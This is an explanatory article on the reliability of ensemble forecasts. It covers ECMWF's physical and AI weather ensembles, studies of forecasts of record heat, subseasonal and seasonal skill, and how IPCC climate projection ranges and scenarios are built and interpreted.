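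Improvements near the ground do not always last through the forecast. In northern winters, the 2024 upgrade improved the CRPS for temperature by 11% at day 1 but only 2% at day 10. Among other changes, the upgrade used temperature readings from weather stations to estimate the starting state, and it makes sense that the benefit of a better starting state fades. For wind, the upgrade improved the CRPS by 12% at day 1 and 6% at day 10, partly because the members now differed more near the ground.

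ECMWF leads other centres in forecasts of the large-scale flow, but not in all forecasts of surface weather. Using TIGGE data, Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble rain forecasts were the best from day 5 onwards, while other centres did better at shorter lead times. The German weather service was ahead for temperature near the ground in the first days. The rain comparison is imperfect because TIGGE stores most forecasts on coarser grids, and centres may average their data onto those grids in different ways.

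### Can users trust the spread?

In the winter of 2024–25, the ensemble's average spread closely matched its average error for the height of the 500 hPa surface. For temperature about 1.5 km up, its spread was too small, more so than in previous years. So even after three decades of tuning, the same ensemble can have the right spread for one quantity and too little for another.

A more demanding test groups forecasts by their spread and compares spread with error in each group. Haiden and colleagues found that at day 6, groups with more spread had correspondingly larger errors. At day 1, spread was only a moderately good guide to error, including in the other centres' ensembles.

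At day 1, the spread depends mostly on the perturbations chosen by the designers, who have to estimate the errors in the analysis without knowing the true state of the atmosphere. By day 6, errors have had time to grow where the atmosphere is unstable, but remain small elsewhere. Errors in the analysis used to check the forecast also matter more at day 1, because forecast errors are still small then.

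The average error in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position has fallen to just under 150 km, the lowest so far. The ensemble's spread in cyclone positions was slightly too small for a few years, then slightly too large in the latest season. This change may come from the model or from an unusually predictable season, but one season has too few cyclones to tell which.

### AI ensembles against physical ones

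ECMWF has run its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physical ensemble since July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI models' errors are typically 5–15% smaller for most quantities in the medium range. For rain, the improvement is about 10%, equivalent to between half a day and a day of lead time.

Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed comparison in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*. They used 207 forecasts, one a day from 20 October 2025 to 12 May 2026. Each forecast had 50 members and ran for 15 days.

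| Quantity | Better ensemble | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and temperature well above the ground | AI | Up to about two days of lead time in the tropics, less elsewhere |
| Temperature near the ground | AI | Substantial, especially in the first week |
| Wind near the ground | Physical | Substantial |
| Position of tropical cyclones | AI | About 12 to 36 hours of lead time |
| Strongest winds in tropical cyclones | Physical | Too weak by 10–15 knots, against 23–30 knots for the AI |
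| Frequency of heavy rain at day 5 | Physical | Both have too little, the AI less than the physical ensemble |

The AI ensemble predicts a storm's track better than the physical ensemble does, but predicts its strength worse. The spread of its members' maximum winds is also much smaller than their error, so someone who used it to decide whether a sea wall would hold could be confidently wrong. The likely cause of these errors is the AI ensemble's coarser grid, although the physical ensemble also underestimates the winds.

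The result for wind near the ground is less certain. In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee of national weather services noted that the AI models performed better for wind too, particularly over Europe and flat terrain. The committee was also looking at single forecasts and an earlier period, which may explain the difference.

The two ensembles also have different problems with spread. AIFS ENS has far too much spread in the first days, as Lang and Magnusson had already found, but from about day 10 its spread matches its error more closely than the physical ensemble's does.

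Polichtchouk and colleagues then tried to combine the strengths of both. They ran each physical member while continually pulling its large-scale temperature and rotation (wavelengths above about 2,000 km) towards those of a matching AI member. The physical model computed the smaller scales itself. The hybrid predicted the large-scale flow about as well as AIFS ENS and gained 12 to 24 hours of lead time for cyclone positions, without making the cyclones weaker. This suggests that the AI's advantage lies mainly in the large-scale flow, and that much of its weakness comes from its coarse grid.

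The hybrid's measured benefit depends on the reference used to score its forecasts. Measured against ECMWF's own analysis, forecasts of temperature near the ground and wind over the sea improved by as much as 15%. Measured against weather station readings, forecasts near the ground improved by mostly 1–3%. An analysis is partly the product of a model, so a forecast can match it better without being much closer to station readings.

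### Record-breaking heat

An AI ensemble could score well on average and still fail in weather more extreme than anything in its training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested this for all land areas in 2022, at lead times from 12 hours to five days. A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than any ERA5 value for the same place, month and time of day from 1979 to 2017.

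They compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. They also corrected the physical ensemble with EMOS, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019, because weather services rarely publish raw output. The last two columns below are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed per 100 forecast |
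|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) | 148 |
| Physical, corrected with EMOS | 9–16% | 14% | 72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | about 95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 97 |

The number of records forecast is the sum of the stated probabilities, so the last column should be close to 100 for a reliable ensemble. The raw physical ensemble underestimated the probability of records, and the corrected one overestimated it.

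The first column is the most striking but also the weakest evidence. It covers only cases in which a record occurred, so even a perfect ensemble would look too low, and a forecaster could reduce misses just by widening the ensemble. The corrected physical ensemble, for example, missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 but forecast too many. The Brier score is better evidence because it also counts false alarms. Both AI ensembles had better Brier scores than the raw physical ensemble at every threshold and lead time.

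The physical ensemble did badly mainly because it had too little spread. Its spread was 65–70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% at five days. Observed temperatures were also above all its members' forecasts far more often than below them all. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member of the physical ensemble had predicted either 36 or 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, particularly GenCast, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

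### The dispute over records

Zhang and colleagues (2026) had found the opposite in a global comparison of forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. The physical model did better than the AI models, which underestimated how often records occur and how extreme they are, especially for heat.

Wessel and colleagues reply that this comparison mostly used single forecasts, which represent different things in the two kinds of model. An AI model trained to minimize squared error produces something close to an average, whereas ECMWF's single high-resolution run is one possible course of the weather and can be as extreme as the weather itself. In more than 80% of the cases where a record occurred in 2022, that run was warmer than the average of the physical ensemble. It therefore also looked better than its own ensemble's average on those days, but this doesn't make a single run a better forecast than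 the ensemble.

The two findings are compatible. Many people use single AI forecasts, and Zhang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rely on one for a warning of record heat. But it doesn't show that AI models lack information about extremes. For heat in 2022, the AI ensembles had more of that information than the physical ensemble.

The size of the AI ensembles' lead depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which contained 795,818 records in 2022, counting each grid point and time separately. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were the same in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles' lead shrank and became inconsistent. The physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, at midnight UTC. The operational AI models had learned from ECMWF's analyses to reproduce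 fine temperature patterns in mountains, but ERA5 smooths these out, so that detail counted as an error.

Thermometers can help to settle this. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The stations also show how much any global ensemble misses locally. Between 50% and 52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, against 62–63% for the physical ensemble. (Part of the reason is that a grid point represents the average over an area, whereas a station can be in a particularly hot spot.)

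The study covers a single year and a single variable, and a few large heatwaves can produce most of a year's records. It also tested the physical ensemble as it was in 2022. ECMWF has since moved that ensemble from an 18 km grid to a 9 km grid and given it a new scheme for model error. The gap could therefore be smaller now, although the physical ensemble's forecasts for the French heatwave of April 2025 were still too cool. The result should not be extended to storms and heavy rain, for which Polichtchouk and colleagues found AIFS ENS weaker.

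### Two to six weeks ahead

After about two weeks, a forecast has lost most of the information in its starting state. Forecasts can still do better than climatology because some parts of the climate system change slowly. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels eastwards around the globe over several weeks and influences weather elsewhere. Another is the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds high above the Arctic in winter. It sometimes breaks down in a "sudden stratospheric warming", which can affect surface weather for weeks.

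At this range, forecasters mostly predict weekly averages, such as whether a week will be among the warmest third for the time of year. The summer of 2026, the warmest on record in western Europe, shows how useful these forecasts can be. ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) compared weekly temperatures over France with forecasts made one to six weeks earlier. The four heatwaves came in the weeks beginning 25 May, 22 June, 6 July and 10 August.

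The forecasts for the first week followed the temperatures well. Those for the second week showed the first three heatwaves at the right time but missed the fourth, as well as a cool spell between the first two. Forecasts further ahead correctly indicated a warm summer in western and central Europe but gave little information about which weeks would be hottest. They also became warmer as the summer went on, possibly because the model started from drier and drier soil.

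A flat line in this comparison shows that the ensemble could not identify the hot weeks with any confidence. It does not show that the probabilities were wrong, because the comparison used the ensemble mean, which smooths out heatwaves that the members forecast for different weeks. Buizza and Richardson give a more impressive example, a heatwave in June 2016 that ECMWF's ensemble indicated up to four weeks ahead. They chose it to illustrate what such forecasts can do, so it is weak evidence of how often the forecasts succeed.

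Haiden and colleagues score the forecasts over whole seasons. Their ROC score is the chance that the forecast gave an event a higher probability in a randomly chosen week when it happened than in one when it didn't. Guessing scores 50%. They compare the forecasts with persistence, which here means assuming that the weather predicted for one period will continue into the next. In recent winters, the forecasts for weeks 3 and 4 beat persistence by a wide margin for the first time, largely because long spells of unchanging weather had been rare, which made persistence a worse forecast.

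Forecast skill in the second week has been rising. For weeks 3 and 4, Haiden and Chevallier describe the upward trend as marginally significant, while the advisory committee saw no robust increase in skill for warm summer weeks or cold winter weeks.

In December 2026, ECMWF announced its first AI ensemble for this range, which is running experimentally. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a version of AIFS ENS that moves forward 24 hours at a time instead of six. It needs a quarter as many steps to reach week 6, so errors have fewer chances to build up. It also has more levels in the stratosphere to represent the polar vortex, and a coarser grid with points about one degree apart.

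ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for AIFS-SUBS and tested it on those five years, because a single year would contain only a few of the events that matter most. AIFS-SUBS matched the skill of the physical ensemble from week 2 to week 6, with markedly smaller average errors. It also predicted the storm activity of the Madden–Julian Oscillation skilfully for about eight days longer than the physical ensemble did, but this large gain in the tropics did not raise its overall skill above the physical ensemble's. On 29 November 2026, AIFS-SUBS forecast temperatures about 1°C above normal in most of Europe for the week of Christmas, and the outcome is not yet known.

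Past years are never a perfectly clean test, because developers know what happened and may make choices that suit it. The AI Weather Quest, a competition that ECMWF runs with the endorsement of the World Meteorological Organization, avoids this problem by asking for forecasts of future weeks. Teams submit forecasts every week, and the organisers publish the scores and add them up over 13-week periods. ECMWF reports that 42 teams took part in the first year. MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft, won the period from December 2025 to February 2026. It is hard to separate skill from luck in 13 weeks, especially with so many teams, so it helps that ECMWF plans to continue the competition as a long-term benchmark (*AI Weather Quest*, 2026).

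### Seasons

Seasonal forecasts depend mostly on the ocean, above all on El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific. ECMWF's seasonal ensemble, SEAS5, gave a good indication that El Niño would give way to La Niña in 2024, although its early forecasts showed the ocean cooling faster than it did. A combined ensemble from several centres estimated the rate somewhat better, but it had a larger spread, mostly because some of its models tend to be too cold and others too warm. Part of the spread therefore reflected known faults in the models rather than uncertainty about the ocean.

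Forecasts of tropical storms show how a seasonal forecast can have the right direction but the wrong size.

| Season | Quantity | SEAS5 forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic 2024 | Tropical storms | 23 ± 4 | 18 |
| Atlantic 2024 | Total cyclone energy | About 100% above average | About 20% above average |
| Western North Pacific 2024 | Total cyclone energy | About 40% below average | 20% below average |
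| South Indian Ocean 2024–25 | Tropical storms | 8 ± 2 | 13 |

SEAS5 correctly predicted an active season in the Atlantic. But 18 storms occurred, and a forecast of the average, about 13, would have been just as close. Both storm counts in the table lie outside the stated ranges. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the ranges being too narrow.

Over Europe, Haiden and colleagues find mostly low or insignificant skill. SEAS5 predicted the warm winter of 2024–25 in Siberia and eastern Europe but not the pattern in North America or the strong warmth in Australia. It forecast above-average temperatures for Europe in most months and was usually right, largely because the climate has warmed. It did not indicate how extreme June 2025 would be in southern Europe.

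Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, graded the reliability of the probabilities from ECMWF's previous seasonal system on a five-point scale, region by region. The grades varied widely, and forecasts of summer rainfall in northern Europe did exceptionally badly. Someone who acts on the probabilities in an unreliable forecast may do worse than someone who uses the climatology.

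O'Reilly and colleagues studied how seasonal forecasts have changed over two decades. There were too few real forecasts to draw conclusions, so they relied mainly on re-forecasts, and they allowed for differences in ensemble size and period. They found significant improvements in the tropics, where forecasts of sea temperatures also improved, but mixed results elsewhere.

### The signal-to-noise paradox

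Most of the errors described so far are forms of overconfidence, in which the members agree too closely, but researchers have found underconfidence in seasonal forecasts for the North Atlantic. Scaife and colleagues (2014), in *Skillful long-range prediction of European and North American winters*, tested a Met Office ensemble on the North Atlantic Oscillation, the pressure difference that largely determines whether northern Europe has a mild, stormy winter or a cold, calm one. Over 20 winters, the ensemble mean had a correlation of about 0.6 with the observed oscillation. But the mean varied so little between winters, compared with the spread among members, that judging by the model alone, these winters seemed almost unpredictable.

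This became known as the signal-to-noise paradox. Here the ensemble mean predicts reality better than it predicts one of the ensemble's members. In a perfect ensemble, it should predict both about equally well, because reality behaves like one more member.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Let z be a slow influence on the winter, such as the temperature of the ocean, scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose that

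real winter = 0.6·z + noise,

each member = 0.2·z + noise,

with enough noise in each case to make the total variance 1. Averaging many members removes their noise and leaves 0.2·z, which has a correlation of 0.2 with any one member and 0.6 with reality. The model responds to the right influence but three times too weakly.

The first practical consequence of the paradox is that the ensemble needs many members, because the signal is small compared with the noise. In this example, the mean of 10 members would have a correlation of 0.33 with reality, the mean of 50 members 0.49, and the mean of 200 members 0.57. A five-day forecast, by contrast, needs only about ten members for a good average.

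The second is that the raw probabilities are too close to 50%. In a winter with z = 1.5, about 62% of the members would be above average, while the true chance of an above-average winter would be 87%. Forecasters could correct this by strengthening the signal, but they would have to know by how much. With only 20 past winters, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the right probability could be anything from 62% to 98%. Because the record is so short, the paradox may also be smaller than it looks. Researchers have not agreed on its cause, although many suspect that models respond too weakly to the ocean or to changes high in the atmosphere.

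### Fewer cases further ahead

Ensemble probabilities are generally better when there are more comparable cases to test them against. A five-day forecast can be tested every day, and the large-scale flow behaves similarly enough from year to year for old cases to remain useful. Five-day probabilities are good and still improving. SEAS5, ECMWF's seasonal system, has re-forecasts for the 36 years from 1981 to 2016, so it covers only 36 winters. ECMWF collects that many five-day forecasts in just over five weeks. It can't collect winters any faster, and adding earlier years doesn't help much, because there were fewer ocean observations and the climate was cooler.

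Record-breaking weather poses the same problem at every lead time, because the past data for a place by definition contain no event as extreme, and combining data from several places adds few independent cases.

Weather near the ground has been harder to forecast than the large-scale flow, even though thousands of stations report it every day, because a valley or a coastline can be smaller than a grid box. Those reports do give forecasters the data to correct many of the errors. EMOS improved the physical ensemble's temperature forecasts for 2022 by 14% at three days ahead, without any change to the model.

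## Climate projections: ranges that depend on a scenario and can seldom be checked

Seasonal forecasters can test their system on 36 past winters, but climate modellers can't check their results for the 2090s until that decade arrives. A weather forecast depends mainly on the current state of the atmosphere, and nearly all trace of today's weather will be gone by the 2090s. The climate of that decade depends much more on how much greenhouse gas people emit before then. Modellers therefore assume a path for emissions and other human influences, called a scenario, and estimate the statistics of future weather under it, such as the average temperature or the number of very hot days a year. This conditional estimate is called a projection.

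In the earlier example, the rule 4x(1−x) puts x below 0.25 one third of the time in the long run. Replacing 4 with 3.9603 makes x eventually settle into a cycle of four values (about 0.500, 0.990, 0.039 and 0.148), so that it is below 0.25 half the time. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere also changes the rule by which the weather develops, and modellers want to know how this changes the long-run frequencies of different kinds of weather. They don't try to start most century-long runs from the current weather.

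### Three sources of uncertainty

Projections for the same decade differ for three reasons, and each needs its own kind of ensemble.

| Source of uncertainty | Why the runs differ | Ensemble that samples it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | Natural fluctuations, such as a run of El Niño years | One model, run many times from different starting states |
| Model uncertainty | Models respond differently to the same greenhouse gases | Many models, run with the same scenario |
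| Scenario uncertainty | People may emit more or less | The same models, run with several scenarios |

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 models and three scenarios to work out how much each source of uncertainty contributes to projections of temperature averaged over a decade. They counted the fluctuations around each run's smooth trend as internal variability, the spread among models within a scenario as model uncertainty, and the differences between the scenarios' averages as scenario uncertainty.

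For the first decade, internal variability made up 40–60% of the total variance in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominated almost everywhere, accounting for more than 70% of the variance near the poles. Scenarios contributed very little for about the first 30 years, but by the ninth decade they mattered most over much of the globe, except at high latitudes, where differences between models were still larger. Arguments about which scenario is realistic therefore matter little to a city planning drainage for the 2040s, but they do matter to the designers of a dam meant to last a century.

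Total uncertainty in global temperature, relative to the expected warming, was smallest about 40 years ahead, so projections do not simply become less useful further into the future. In the first years the expected warming is small compared with natural fluctuations, and later the projections from different models and scenarios diverge. For the British Isles, where natural fluctuations are larger than in the global average, the minimum came at about 65 years.

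The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reviewed this method in its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6, 2021). The method wrongly counts some natural fluctuations as differences between models, because they last for decades and look like part of a run's trend. Ensembles of one model avoid this problem, because their members differ only through internal variability. These ensembles showed that the method works reasonably well for global temperature but underestimates internal variability at the local scale. Across 50 runs of the Canadian model CanESM5, the range of global temperature in a single year, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, was slightly less than 0.4°C. In some other models it was 0.5°C or a little over 0.6°C.

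Research can reduce some of these uncertainties more than others. Starting a run from the current state of the ocean helps for about a decade, after which chaos prevents any further gain. Better models and observations can reduce model uncertainty at every lead time. Scenario uncertainty depends on what people decide to do, which climate models don't calculate.

### What the IPCC's ranges mean

AR6 used five main scenarios. Their names combine a Shared Socioeconomic Pathway (SSP), which is a story about population, economic growth and technology, with the approximate radiative forcing in 2100. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that makes it warm or cool. In Allan, Arias and colleagues, *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), the IPCC gives the warming in 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900 for each scenario, including these two:

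| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP2-4.5 (intermediate) | Around current levels until mid-century, then falling | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 (very high) | Roughly double by 2050 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

"Very likely" has a fixed meaning. The IPCC's scale assigns a range of probabilities to each term:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
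| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The terms overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, though readers may not understand them this way. The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees. The two scales can vary independently. For example, AR6 gives a very likely range of 2–5°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence in the lower limit but medium confidence in the upper one.

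Each 90% temperature range covers only uncertainty about how the climate would respond if its scenario came about. Readers cannot derive a 90% range for actual warming from the table, because AR6 did not assess how likely the scenarios are. If SSP2-4.5 and SSP5-8.5 were the only possible scenarios, two people who agreed completely about the physics could still disagree about the chance of more than 3.5°C of warming. That chance is roughly 5% under SSP2-4.5 and roughly 90% under SSP5-8.5. Someone who gives SSP5-8.5 a 2% chance gets an overall probability of 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90% = 6.7%, while someone who gives it a 30% chance gets about 30%.

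### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) designed the newest set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and deliberately gave them no probabilities. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning its chance of occurring is not negligible. Other researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but according to Van Vuuren and colleagues, these depend on subjective judgments that many in the field do not share.

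Emissions also differ from rain in principle, because a rain forecast does not change the rain, whereas governments use climate projections to decide how much to emit. If they respond to an alarming projection by cutting emissions, the scenario behind it becomes less likely. A government comparing two policies needs to know what would follow from each, and the probability that it will choose one of them does not help with that.

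But a port authority has no influence over global emissions and still has to decide how high to build. If it designs for SSP5-8.5, it is treating that scenario as likely enough to justify the expense, even if no one states a probability. When scenarios come without probabilities, the people using them have to judge the likelihoods themselves, and they usually know less about energy systems than the scenarios' designers do.

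This happened with SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5, which many studies presented as "business as usual". In a 2020 commentary, Hausfather and Peters called SSP5-8.5 highly unlikely and SSP2-4.5 likely. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied the same year that RCP8.5 matched cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 better than the other RCP scenarios did. That match is weak evidence about 2100, because the scenarios start from the same point and differ little in their first 15 years. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have recently grown more slowly than in the scenario.

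### The new scenarios

The new set is for CMIP7, the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. (AR6 relied on the sixth phase, CMIP6.) It has seven scenarios:

| Scenario | Path of emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with countries abandoning climate policies |
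| High-to-Low | Like High until after mid-century, then falling to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then falling to net zero carbon dioxide by 2100 |
| Low | Low enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible and is back to 1.5°C by 2100 |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by more, then returns to it by 2100 as people remove more greenhouse gas than they emit |

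In the High scenario, emissions in 2100 are about a third above today's, whereas in SSP5-8.5 they double by 2050. A simple climate model gives central estimates of warming by 2100 that range from about 1.5°C in the lowest scenarios to almost 3.5°C in High. The estimate for High is below AR6's best estimate of 4.4°C for SSP5-8.5 mostly because of a revised judgment about how much people will emit, rather than a lower estimate of the planet's sensitivity to greenhouse gases. Warming could still be much higher than the central estimate, and IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of scenario modellers, notes that it could exceed 4°C by 2100.

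The low end of the scenario range has also changed. Emissions since 2020 have been higher than many of the old low scenarios assumed, and in preliminary estimates even the lowest new scenario exceeds 1.5°C of warming at some point this century.

Van Vuuren and colleagues try to prevent a repeat of the "business as usual" confusion. They describe High as a deep departure from current trends, in which renewable energy might stop getting cheaper, for example because materials run short. It would require more fossil fuel than all known reserves that are worth extracting at current prices. Medium assumes that governments adopt no new climate policies for the rest of the century, and it leaves out targets they have announced but not yet backed with policies, so it is not a most likely case either.

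A commentary from the American think tank AEI objects that, without a formal assessment of plausibility, nobody can tell how the designers identified the "highest plausible" scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that plausibility is subjective. They expect people to consider the extreme scenarios less likely than the middle ones, but leave it to other researchers to estimate by how much. Those likelihoods matter a great deal for estimating the damage a country should expect, but hardly at all for testing whether a flood barrier would survive bad conditions. The political scientist Roger Pielke stresses that High is an exploratory scenario, not a reference for damage estimates.

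The new experiments also change what the models calculate. In CMIP6, most models received the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air as an input. In CMIP7, most will receive emissions instead and calculate how much the oceans and forests absorb. The models' estimates of this absorption differ, so the ranges may widen to include uncertainty that the earlier ranges left out, even though nobody has become less certain.

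Some uncertainties remain outside every scenario. The emissions paths leave out the damage climate change would do to economies and farming. This makes the High scenario harder to judge, because the damage would be largest there. Future volcanic activity is set at its long-term average. AR6 mentions other possibilities that the projections leave out altogether, including further pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and breakthroughs such as fusion power.

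### Why a count of models is not a probability

When 30 of 50 members of a weather ensemble predict rain, forecasters can justify turning that count into a probability, because they have compared thousands of such counts with the weather that followed. Nobody can make that comparison for the climate of the 2090s, so if 30 of 40 climate models project less summer rain for a region in that decade, the count by itself does not justify saying that the chance of less rain is 75%.

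The models are also not a random sample. Each is a centre's best attempt, and Hawkins and Sutton call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Centres also share ideas and code. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) compared the models' output in *Climate model genealogy* and found that most models closely resembled their own predecessors, and that some also resembled models from other centres with which they had exchanged code.

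The effect on the evidence can be large. If the errors of M models all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average of the models is only as accurate as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.9, and adding a thousand more models of the same kind would only bring it to 2. The same arithmetic would apply to several AI systems that had learned from similar data and agreed about what a plan would lead to.

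The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) that agreement among today's models does not, by itself, justify much extra confidence in a projection, because the models may all leave out the same process. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues concluded in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007) that the range across models shows possibilities that nobody can yet rule out, but that the true range may be wider.

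In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) took the rule 4x(1−x) as the model and a slightly different rule as reality. They showed that the model's probabilities can be badly misleading even if its starting states are perfect. A hand calculation illustrates this. Suppose reality follows 3.99x(1−x), which differs from the model by a quarter of one per cent. Starting from 0.3, every member of the ensemble described earlier is at about 0.448 after eight steps, so the ensemble gives no chance of a value below 0.25, but the real value is 0.011. Long-run statistics can also be wrong. If the real coefficient is 3.9603, only 1% lower than the model's, half of the real values are below 0.25, compared with a third in the model.

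The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected in 2016 that one cannot infer much about climate models from a rule with a single variable, and that a model's reliability depends on the question it is used to answer. Global temperature is a favourable case, because a planet that absorbs more energy than it emits has to warm until the two balance again. Few such simple constraints apply to rainfall in one valley.

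Shared code also matters much more for some questions than for others. The IPCC describes a test on the previous generation of models, in which researchers treated any two with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one model. This substantially changed how far the models agreed about the future of El Niño, but it changed the average and range of projected global warming over the century by much less than 0.1°C. Such a test cannot detect a mistake common to all the models.

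Finally, the IPCC gives a range a lower probability than the share of models that fall inside it. For most quantities, in both AR6 and the report before it, the IPCC described the range that contains 90% of the models (from the 5th to the 95th percentile) as "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%. If the chance is exactly 66% and the distribution is bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 1.7 times that of the models. The wider distribution allows for errors that the models share, but the factor comes from expert judgment. Weather forecasters can estimate such a correction from past cases, as they do with EMOS.

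### Hot models

CMIP6 caused problems for this approach because many of the new models warmed much more than their predecessors. One measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed at that level. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 27% of the CMIP6 models had a higher sensitivity than any model in the previous generation, and 18% were above 5°C. The IPCC traces the higher sensitivity to clouds, which amplify warming about 20% more strongly in the new models.

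Other evidence had meanwhile narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity, to 2.5–4°C in AR6. The most sensitive models reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. The new models were therefore not in themselves a reason to raise the projections, as they would have been if every model counted equally.

For global temperature, AR6 therefore stopped counting each model equally. It averaged the results of three studies, which had adjusted the CMIP6 projections according to how well the models matched past warming, and combined them with an emulator, a very simple model that imitates the large ones. The physics behind the emulator fits on one line:

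F = (λ + κ) · T.

In the equation F = (λ + κ)T, F is the forcing and T is the warming. For each degree of warming, the planet radiates an extra λ watts per square metre to space, and the deep ocean takes up κ. Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre. If the sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from that doubling, is 3°C, then λ = 4/3 = 1.33, because the ocean has stopped taking up heat by then. If the warming at the moment of doubling, after a gradual rise in carbon dioxide, is 1.8°C, then λ + κ = 4/1.8 = 2.22 and κ = 0.89. Researchers can estimate both temperatures from the warming so far, ancient climates and studies of individual processes such as cloud formation. They can then calculate the global temperature for any scenario without averaging the large models.

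The IPCC's assessed warming is lower than the raw models projected. For SSP5-8.5, the raw models gave 2.7–5.7°C by 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, while the IPCC's assessed range is about 2.4–4.8°C. Carbon Brief puts the assessed warming in 2100 at 0.2–0.7°C below the average of the raw models, depending on the scenario.

This worked only for global temperature and a few quantities closely linked to it, such as sea level. Someone who studies floods or crops needs daily rainfall for a region, which the emulator doesn't supply, and many researchers went back to averaging all the models. A guest article in Carbon Brief, whose authors had also set out their advice in *Nature*, suggests two ways around this. One is to drop every model whose warming at the moment of doubling lies outside 1.4–2.2°C. That removes about 40% of the models and reproduces the IPCC's global projections closely. It also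 discards whatever those models get right about things that depend little on a model's sensitivity, such as the risk of drought in the south-western United States.

They also suggest looking at what each model projects for 2°C of global warming, whenever it gets there. A hot model may reach 2°C decades too early and still give a reasonable picture of rainfall at that level of warming. Researchers can use the assessed projections to estimate separately when the world would reach 2°C, and under which emissions. This method is less reliable for quantities that also depend on how fast the planet warms.

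Very high sensitivities remain possible, so hot models are still useful for studying the worst cases. Rugenstein, Dhame and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the SST Pattern Problem and the Hot Model Problem*, found that models that fail to reproduce short-term swings in the temperature difference between the eastern and western Pacific tend to have high sensitivity. They think understanding this link could give physical reasons for trusting such models more or less, but that finding out which will take substantial research.

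### How past projections turned out

Some projections are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) collected 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001, 14 from scientific papers and 3 from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with the warming observed from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. They counted a projection as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming rates included zero.

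By this test, 10 of the 17 were consistent, four had too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its authors guessed wrongly what people would emit. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given increase in forcing,

3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing),

where 3.7 is their figure for the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. They then made the same calculation for the real world, using estimates of the forcing that had actually occurred. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

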